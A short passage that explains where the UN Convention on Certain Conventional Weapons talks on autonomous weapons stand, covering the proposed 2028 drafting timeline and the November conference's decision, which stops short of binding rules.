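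There is currently no binding rule. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a treaty. In October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the November review conference, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Seven other countries had wanted a draft a year earlier. On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing states to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). States will decide after the drafting is finished whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The experts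 who resume work in 2027 can still change the clause on mission parameters, including its qualifier.
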